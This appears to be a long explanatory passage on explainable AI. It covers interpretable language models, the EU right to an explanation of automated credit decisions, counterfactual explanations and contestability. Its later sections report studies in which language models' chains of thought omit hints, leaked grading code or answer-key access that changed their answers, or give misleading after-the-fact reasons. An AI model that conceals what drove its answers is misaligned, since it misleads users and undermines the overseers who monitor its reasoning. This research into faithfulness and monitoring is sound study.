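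Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide this choice, and that anyone who reports a faithfulness score should justify the choice. A defendant who wants to know whether correcting a wrong arrest record would lower the score needs the comparison without the arrests, while an auditor who wants to know whether arrests alone can produce a high score needs the comparison with only the arrests. The purpose may not settle every detail, though. When the researchers examined how a US bank chooses the reasons it gives refused applicants, they found that the setting justified only some of the choices in the bank's procedure and left others open.

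### Building interpretability into a language model

Rudin's alternative is harder to apply to language models, which have billions of parameters and no short list of meaningful features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build some interpretability into a model during training. The model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring hidden tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

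Just before the output, the network passes its results through a layer of concepts that people can name. The score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and an unnamed remainder. If the word "bail" scored 6, for example, 4 points might come from a concept for criminal courts, 1 from other named concepts and 1 from the remainder. A user can weaken or strengthen a concept to change the output without retraining the model. Hiding an input token also gives an estimate of how much it mattered. The model was trained with hidden tokens, so this avoids the unfamiliar inputs that cause trouble for SHAP.

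The approach requires extra work to prepare the data. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. In tests across a thousandfold range of computing power, models with the layer performed slightly worse than models without it, but the gap did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, and it provides little evidence about the much larger leading models.

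Steerling-8B is also not interpretable in the way the rule list is. The sum shows how the concepts produced a token, but a large neural network computes how active each concept is. A person could learn that the concept for criminal courts contributed 4 points to "bail" without being able to follow how the network computed that concept's activity.

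## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Northpointe could keep the COMPAS formula secret from the defendants it scored, but in the European Union a person can often demand an explanation of an automated score. A dispute over a phone contract settled much of what that explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, based on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her.

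An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The company had not given CK "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the assessment, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The Administrative Court of Vienna had to enforce this decision but was unsure what the company must do in practice. In February 2022 it referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, and asked what CK should receive and what would happen if the company claimed that some of it was a trade secret. The heading of the CJEU's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), also lists the accuracy of the information as an issue, a natural question because CK had been refused despite a good score.

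### What the Court required

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data, must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let the person understand which of their personal data the controller used and how, and enable them to challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

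The Court's words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful as well as understandable. Under the ISO/IEC draft, by contrast, a bank could explain a refusal with a rule that its network had never used.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this.

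A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at risk. The ruling also addressed an Austrian provision on this, Section 4(6) of the Data Protection Act, according to datenschutz-notizen. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore keep part of its method from CK only if the authority or court allowed it.

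Dun & Bradstreet could also have argued that it only supplied an assessment and that the operator refused the contract. The CJEU had already addressed this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating the probability that someone will meet their payment commitments is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" (as quoted by Michalsons) on the result when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. Without this ruling, an agency could have replied that it only calculated a number, and a lender could have replied that it didn't know how the number was calculated. It is still unclear how much weight a lender can give to other evidence before it no longer draws "strongly" on the score.

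### Finding the nearest approval

The Court suggested a kind of information that computer scientists already called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly with the GDPR in mind. They wanted people to understand a decision, have grounds to contest it and know what to change to get a better result next time. A company can provide a counterfactual explanation without publishing its model, so the idea is also attractive where trade secrets are involved.

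Suppose that a lender uses the formula

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 2 × number of late payments

and approves anyone with a score of at least 10. An applicant with an income of €24,000 and three late payments scores 12 − 6 = 6, so the lender refuses her. With an income of €32,000 she would have scored 16 − 6 = 10. With one late payment she would have scored 12 − 2 = 10. Either change would have led to approval.

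For a more complicated model, a program has to search for such changes. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the original application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the desired output, in this case 10. The squared term measures how far the altered application's score is from the desired score, and d measures how much the program has changed the application. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and repeats the search with a larger λ until the output is close enough to y′. With a complicated model, the search can get stuck in several places, so the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

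The distance adds up the changes to the separate features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. If five past applicants earned 20, 24, 28, 40 and 60 thousand euros, the median is 28. Their distances from it are 8, 4, 0, 12 and 32, and the median of those distances is 8. If the richest applicant had earned 600 thousand instead of 60, the MAD would still be 8, so one extreme case has little influence. Dividing by the MAD also gives the same result whether the lender records income in euros or in thousands of euros.

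With a MAD of 8 for income and 1 for late payments, raising the applicant's score by one point adds 0.25 to the distance if her income changes and 0.5 if her late payments change. The search therefore changes only her income. At λ = 1 it stops at €31,750, where her score is 9.875 and the lender would still refuse her. At λ = 10 it stops at €31,975, and as λ grows further, the result approaches €32,000.

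Measuring distance by adding up the separate changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. If the program used ordinary straight-line distance with the same scaling, it would return an income of €30,400 and 2.6 late payments.

### Several true answers

An application scores exactly 10 whenever its income in thousands equals 20 + 4 × late payments. The table shows four such applications and their distances from the applicant for two possible MADs of income.

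| Income (€) | Late payments | Distance if income's MAD is 8 | Distance if income's MAD is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 28,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 24,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The nearest approval involves a higher income if past applicants' incomes varied widely, and fewer late payments if their incomes were similar. The formula and the applicant are the same in both cases, so the reason she gets depends on the other people in the data.

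A lender could also choose the counterfactual that suits it best. If the model used her postcode as well, a different postcode alone might have got her approved. The lender could instead send her the counterfactual about income, which would be true but give her no reason to suspect that her address had counted against her. Showing several counterfactuals makes such an omission less likely but doesn't rule it out.

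The applicant may be able to act on the row with a higher income, but not on the row with one late payment, because she can't go back and pay two bills on time. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives a similar example of an applicant aged 55 who learns that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. Advice that an applicant can follow, such as cancelling some credit cards, is called recourse.

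An explanation of why the lender refused this applicant should mention her late payments, which lowered her score by six points. Advice about her next application might leave them out and focus on income. A program that considers only changes she can make will give better advice but a less complete explanation. If the lender presents this advice as its reasons, she may never learn that the late payments mattered.

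Unlike an explanation, advice also has to make the applicant more likely to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse should change both the decision and the outcome being predicted. If the applicant does a month of overtime just before she reapplies, she might get a score of 10 without being any better able to keep up repayments for five years. The lender might also have retrained its model by then, in which case an income of €32,000 may no longer be enough.

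With the formula above, she can be sure that an income of €33,000 would also have led to approval, but a counterfactual for a black box doesn't give her that assurance. Günther and colleagues distinguish a strong counterfactual, the nearest input with a different outcome, from a weak one, which is any input with a different outcome. Practical search programs often can't guarantee that a counterfactual is strong. If €32,000 is a weak counterfactual, the model might also have approved her at €27,000. Even if it is a strong one, the model might refuse her at €33,000. Günther and colleagues proved that counterfactuals can be uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, but become informative if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change.

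### Three European rights and an American notice

CK relied on the GDPR, but two newer EU laws also include a right to an explanation.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, its significance and the expected consequences | May 2018 |
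| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, as first scheduled |

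The directive has the lowest threshold because it requires only that automated processing was "involved", as Górski notes. Under the GDPR, a lender can argue that an employee made the real decision, although the SCHUFA ruling makes this harder. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, and consumers can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review of the decision. But the directive concerns credit agreements, so it helps a loan applicant more than someone in CK's position.

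Article 86 covers other decisions, such as those in recruitment, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the directive already covers that. The start date in the table comes from an April 2025 consumer manual by the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use Article 86 may need to check the date again.

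In its 2026 position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, the European consumer organisation BEUC calls the Article 86 right essential for accountability and redress. By contrast, *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that such rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act takes a simpler approach by requiring a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary on the rules, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against her. The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with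 the average among people who only just passed.

Suppose those people averaged €26,000 in income and 1.5 late payments. They got 13 points for income and lost 3 for late payments. The refused applicant got 12 and lost 6, so she was 1 point behind on income and 3 behind on late payments. Her notice would therefore list late payments first. With a MAD of 8 for income, her nearest counterfactual mentioned only income. Both explanations are accurate, but someone who received both might reasonably think one was a mistake.

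### "Regulatory fiction"

Before the ruling in CK's case, some national courts had accepted explanations that contained little about the individual. Górski cites a decision by a court of appeal in Amsterdam that required only the aggregate weights, which apply across all cases, and a similar decision by Austria's Federal Administrative Court. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had wanted both the aggregate weights and the reasons for the particular result.

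The weights in the lender's formula and the applicant's own data are enough to work out her score. This isn't true of models in which one feature changes the effect of another. An applicant who knew only the overall weights of such a model could misjudge what lowered her score.

Górski also argues that companies can comply with the law by giving people technical explanations that they can't use, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". Developers designed tools such as LIME and SHAP mainly to help other developers find errors. When researchers showed lawyers the output of such tools, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found it completely unlike the explanations they normally worked with.

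Górski proposes a justification instead, like the one a judge gives for a ruling. A judge is expected to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the brain activity behind the decision. A judge can't write only that an expert witness decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to cite only a credit score either. It should tell the applicant which data it considered, why those data are relevant to repayment and how it used the score in its decision.

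The evidence supports part of this argument. Raw attributions confuse people without training, but that doesn't show that a plain letter based on them would confuse people too. "Your three late payments lowered your score by six points" is a technical explanation, and most people could understand it. Górski thinks banks settle for simple, accurate models and use explanations mainly for internal development, and he bases this on a study of banks and supervisors as well as his own experience.

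Unlike MYCIN's traces, a justification can be written without looking at what the model did, so the applicant may spend her time contesting the wrong point. Górski wants the right to cover technical explanations as well as justifications, but accepts that the model's exact workings may stay hidden. His proposal therefore also needs the Court's requirement to describe what the controller "actually applied".

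Lawyers and computer scientists have so far done little together to close this gap. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

### Can an explanation reveal a wrong decision?

The Court wants people to be able to challenge a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues investigated whether common explanation methods give them grounds to do so. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong and needs evidence that would persuade the lender to reverse it, whereas recourse assumes the decision was right.

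A lending decision can be wrong in two senses. The lender wants to approve people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake by its own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision normatively incorrect. But the lender can't know in advance who will repay, so it approves people whose probability of repayment is above some threshold. If it refuses someone whose features put her above that threshold, the decision is epistemically incorrect. If an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying is approved, then loses her job and defaults, approving her was a normative mistake but not an epistemic one.

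People often notice a possible error when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and searched for the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. For one applicant, that change was asking for a larger loan, 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. It is hard to see why wanting to borrow more should make someone more creditworthy. The tree was a poor model. It was 68% accurate on data in which 70% of people were good risks, so approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate.

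Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if two nearly identical people deserve the same decision and get different ones, the model has made a mistake about one of them. The mistake could be the approval, so the conflict doesn't show that the lender should have approved this applicant.

They illustrate this with an example. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, and its model doubles the true chance of everyone below 50%. The lender refuses an applicant whose true chance is 20%, because the model estimates 40%, and approves another whose true chance is 26%, because the model estimates 52%. The first applicant's counterfactual shows that a tiny improvement would have changed the result, which makes her refusal look arbitrary. But the refusal was correct, and the mistake was to approve the second applicant.

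LIME can mislead in a different way. Above 50%, the model in this example estimates the chance as 2 − 2x, where x is the true chance, so its estimate falls as the true chance rises. Someone with a true chance of 60% gets an estimate of 80%, and LIME correctly gives her a negative slope. That slope is absurd, but the model correctly approves her and everyone close to her, so the explanation reveals inaccurate estimates but no wrong decisions.

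These results concern the accuracy of a decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. If an explanation shows that a bank refused someone because of a characteristic it may not lawfully use, she may have grounds for a complaint even if she would not have repaid. Górski likewise says that an explanation can provide evidence of age discrimination in a legal case. A faithful explanation may be enough for this purpose, provided it includes the characteristic in question.

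### What the refused applicant would need

Suppose the lender sends the applicant with three late payments this letter: "We used your income of €24,000 and your three late payments. They gave you a score of 6, and we require 10. With an income of €32,000 or only one late payment, we would have approved your application." The letter identifies the data, describes their effect and includes the comparison the Court suggested. It probably meets the standard in CK's case, though it may also need a sentence on how the lender calculates the score.

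The letter is most useful if the data are wrong. If the applicant checks her records and finds that two of the late payments belong to someone with the same name, her correct score is 10 and she has a strong case. If only one is wrong, her score rises to 8 and the lender can still refuse her. She knows in advance how much she has to prove because the letter includes the counterfactual.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend going further by letting people see all the data the lender holds about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs. They point out that if correcting an input changes the outcome, that is a good reason to reverse the decision, as long as the model is right. The lender can hardly dispute that the model is right, because it relies on the same model for all its other customers.

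If the data are correct, the letter gives her little basis for contesting the refusal. She can't tell from it whether people with a score of 6 usually repay, or whether another equally good model would have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders answer the second question by training many models with the same procedure, varying choices such as the random seed, and reporting how many would approve the applicant.

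Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse her and 30 approve her. At least 30% of the models are then wrong about her, because 70 are wrong if she should be approved and 30 are wrong if she should be refused. This is not the chance that her refusal is wrong, since the mistaken models may be the ones that approve her. But the disagreement shows that her result depended partly on which model the lender happened to use, which is a good reason for a person to review her case. Even if the models all agreed, they could all be making the same mistake because they were trained on the same faulty data.

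The applicant may also have information that the formula doesn't use. For example, all three late payments may date from one month in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence if it would change the correct decision. They argue that the lender should consider it because a decision should rest on all the available evidence. They support this with a theorem that giving an ideal model more features does not increase the number of normatively incorrect decisions it makes.

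This is true if the lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a lender requires more than 80% and every applicant appears to have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and about 15% of its decisions are wrong. New information then shows that half of the applicants are certain to repay and the other half have a 70% chance. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, so about 35% of its decisions are wrong, though it makes no bad loans. A lender with an 80% threshold in effect treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a wrong refusal, so it is still better off with the information. More evidence is therefore still worth considering, but it doesn't guarantee fewer wrong refusals.

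Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest an automated decision. In Freiesleben and colleagues' reading of the law, this right would be almost meaningless without the kinds of evidence they describe, and explanations from standard methods are not enough to comply with it. In CK's case the Court required an account of the procedure and the data, but the press release mentions no duty to train a hundred models or let customers test alternative inputs.

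Lenders would have reasons to resist such a duty. Extra models cost money and must meet standards of fairness, test access could expose trade secrets, and staff would have to read every hospital letter. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. This is easier to accept for a mortgage than for a phone contract at €10 a month, where an hour of an employee's time might cost more than the operator would earn from the customer in several months.

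## When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can be asked why it gave an answer, and it will reply in ordinary sentences. The reply seems to meet Ribeiro and colleagues' definition of an explanation without any surrogate, baseline or heat map, because it relates parts of the input to the output in text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used a chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

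MYCIN's explanations matched its reasoning because the program translated the rules it had run. No similar process links a language model's stated reasons to its computation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that these models learn to imitate how people explain human decisions. A reply can therefore explain well how a person would have reached the answer without accurately describing how the network reached it.

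### Before and after the answer

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer. It produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text so far, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But the network may already favour one answer after processing the question, in which case the reasoning changes nothing. Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, it may leave out another influence, such as a hint in the question.

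An explanation written after the answer can't have affected it. The model generates the explanation from the question, the answer and the request for reasons, and may describe a textbook method that it didn't use. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when someone asks how it added 36 and 59. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that one model's description of its "creative" writing process isn't introspection. They do count as introspection a case in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

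Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before the visible answer, which often includes a shorter explanation.

### The answer is always (A)

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) gave early evidence that a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the model's answer. People often put a few solved examples before a question to show a model what kind of answer they want. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in these examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". They then gave the models new questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

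*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that patterns such as the order of the options in the examples shifted the models' answers, but the models left these patterns out of their written reasoning. Someone who read only the argument for a wrong answer would look for a mistake in its facts or logic and would have no reason to suspect the order of the options.

*The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, a forum post that criticises later uses of this evidence, explains how the experiment ruled out the possibility that the answer depended only on the written reasoning. If it had, prompts that led to similar reasoning would have led to the same answer. Instead, a feature that never appeared in the reasoning changed the answer.

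This trick works much less well on newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried a similar pattern on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They gave the models three examples in which the correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the new question was a different option, the models chose B only 1–2% of the time. However, three examples may be too few to establish a pattern, and the models could answer most of these questions correctly without help.

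### Counting the hints that the reasoning mentions

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added six kinds of more direct hints to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. When a model changed its answer to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that acknowledged it.

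Some answers would have changed without a hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The study corrected for this by assuming that chance changes spread evenly over the options. Suppose researchers ask 100 questions with four options each. After they add hints, 40 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to the other two options. Chance accounts for about 5 moves per option, so the hint caused about 35 of the 40. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 14 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 14/35, or 40%.

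When a model's answers change by chance, though, the changes don't always spread evenly across the possible answers. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If METR had added a hint to the correct answer before the second run, it could have mistaken those 16 changes for hidden use of the hint.

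### The hint test in 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs in all. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Young's faithfulness rate is

number of followed hints that the reasoning acknowledges ÷ number of followed hints

and came to 7,161/10,276, or 69.7%. The lowest rate for a single model was 39.7% and the highest 89.9%. Models acknowledged a hint about the answer they had supposedly given in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time, but one about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time.

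These rates are for the reasoning as a whole. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the same researcher searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. Of the cases where a model had followed a hint, 55.4% had such words in the thinking text but not in the answer, and 11.8% had them in neither.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Hint words in the thinking text but not in the answer |
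|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B has one of the best rates in the first column, but none of its 819 visible answers contained a hint word, so a person who read only those answers would not learn that a hint had played a part. The word search is crude because terms such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons, especially in a long thinking text. Such false matches could exaggerate the gap, but they can hardly explain why one model's answers contained no hint words at all.

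DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. This doesn't necessarily mean the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and a different language model judged what counted as an acknowledgement. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a 2026 post on experiments run by an automated research system from Redwood Research, shows that the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Claude Opus 4.8 judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to be far more faithful than the older Claude 3 Opus did on the same transcripts. The older judge's result was close to Anthropic's published figure.

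The Redwood experiments covered 30 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every model still followed some of the hints, although Anthropic's own reports on its newer models had described the test as no longer workable because the models hardly used them. The newer Claude models did follow hints less often than those in the 2025 study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also followed a newer variant of the "(A)" pattern, in which a black square marked the correct answer in each of ten examples and then a wrong option in the real question. The model chose the marked option on 24% of eligible questions.

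All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after excluding questions that the models could sometimes answer correctly on a second attempt. Young used only wrong hints, which may have raised the acknowledgment rates in that study. For the newest models, the Redwood experiments also had to rely on summaries, since the developers don't release the full reasoning. The summaries from the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints those models had followed, but an outsider can't tell whether the original reasoning did.

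Afolabi and colleagues found a similar problem in medical answers. When they added a plain statement that a wrong option was correct, GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the statement in about half of these cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. Following the statement isn't necessarily a fault, because a user might want the model to trust it. But a patient who read an explanation that left it out would mistake the answer for an independent medical judgement.

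### Changing the reasoning itself

Hint tests change the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning and watched whether the answer followed. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, and altered its chains of thought in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point.
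- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They reworded it.

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, another of the options. In this case the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

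Writing out the complete reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy over answering directly on any task, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from extra computing time alone. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording did not carry useful information. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

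Afolabi and colleagues ran a related test on the 2025 models. They blacked out the parts of the question that corresponded to each reasoning step, one at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. That is weak evidence against the reasoning, because two symptoms may each be enough for the same diagnosis, in which case removing either one changes nothing. Removing a defendant's arrests likewise had no effect while the charges remained.

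### Predicting the next answer

Another test measures whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said no.

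The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about the model. Chen and colleagues measure this by precision, the share of a reader's predictions that match the model's answers to related questions. They count only questions for which the explanation lets the reader predict an answer. If the reader can predict answers to eight questions and six match the model's, precision is 6/8, or 75%.

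GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would often be right too. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision was unrelated to how highly people rated an explanation's accuracy and logic, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more faithful.

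A reader might have predicted many of those answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without one. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. Suppose that a language model judges whether a patient has heart disease, and that someone must predict its answers for 100 similar patients. Knowing only its first answer, they get 70 right. After they read its explanation, which says that the patient's age was decisive, they get 80 right. The NSG is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 33%, because the explanation removed a third of the errors.

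Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real records on subjects such as health and income, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. NSG averaged 43% for diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

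In one of those dilemmas, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation. It chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

The predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show that such explanations would have helped the clinicians who saw biased diagnoses. It also doesn't settle how much of the benefit came from knowledge of the particular model. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. A model's own explanation was consistently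 better, but any model that offered sensible reasons for the same answer could provide about nine tenths of the benefit.

### When the model has to write the steps

METR argues that researchers are wrong to require a chain of thought to report everything that influenced an answer. It compares the text to a scratchpad. A model that needs several steps to work out an answer has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. But it can take in a hint such as "the answer is (A)" in one pass through its network, without writing anything down. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* similarly argues that training rewards a model for correct answers, so the model benefits from writing down intermediate results but not particularly from listing whatever nudged it.

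To test this, METR's researchers gave models mathematics problems the models could not solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers looked for runs in which the model used the clue but neither mentioned it nor showed the main steps in deciphering it. They found at most three among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing out the steps.

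By this standard, reasoning can be informative even if it is partly false. In METR's example, a model has the clue "7 + 8 × 2" but writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2. It then adds 7 and answers 23. The reader learns how the model calculated 23 but gets a false account of where the numbers came from.

A second model that saw the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. This may have been easier than monitoring a model in ordinary use, because the researchers had told the models to use the clues, which often made the reasoning look odd.

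Lanham and colleagues' results partly support the scratchpad view. Written reasoning raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, and the answers to those problems depended on it most. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without the reasoning, and the answers hardly depended on it. But the answers to a set of logic questions also depended heavily on the reasoning, although it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise finds that some of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests is incompleteness, meaning that the text omits an influence but doesn't misrepresent the rest.

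This is a good defence of reading the reasoning on hard problems, but it offers little to someone who wants to know why a model turned them down. METR accepts that a model could consider a protected characteristic when reviewing a CV without leaving any trace in the text. A bank's language model could likewise mark an applicant down for their postcode, and its reasoning would then omit the fact the applicant most needed to know.

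### Training models to report on themselves

If ordinary training doesn't make self-reports accurate, developers can train for accuracy directly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers used extra training to give two models random preferences. A model choosing between flats, for instance, might learn to give great weight to ceiling height and little to rent. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 on kinds of choice that this training had not covered.

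The models could not have guessed the answers from common sense, because the preferences were random. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers also collected choices and reports in separate conversations, so the models could not infer their preferences from their earlier choices. The training also improved reports about preferences that the models already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

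These checks don't show that a model observes its own decisions. The extra training may have stored a fact such as "I care about ceiling height", which the model later retrieves. Such a fact could describe the model's usual behaviour well and still be wrong about a single case, such as an answer that a hint changed.

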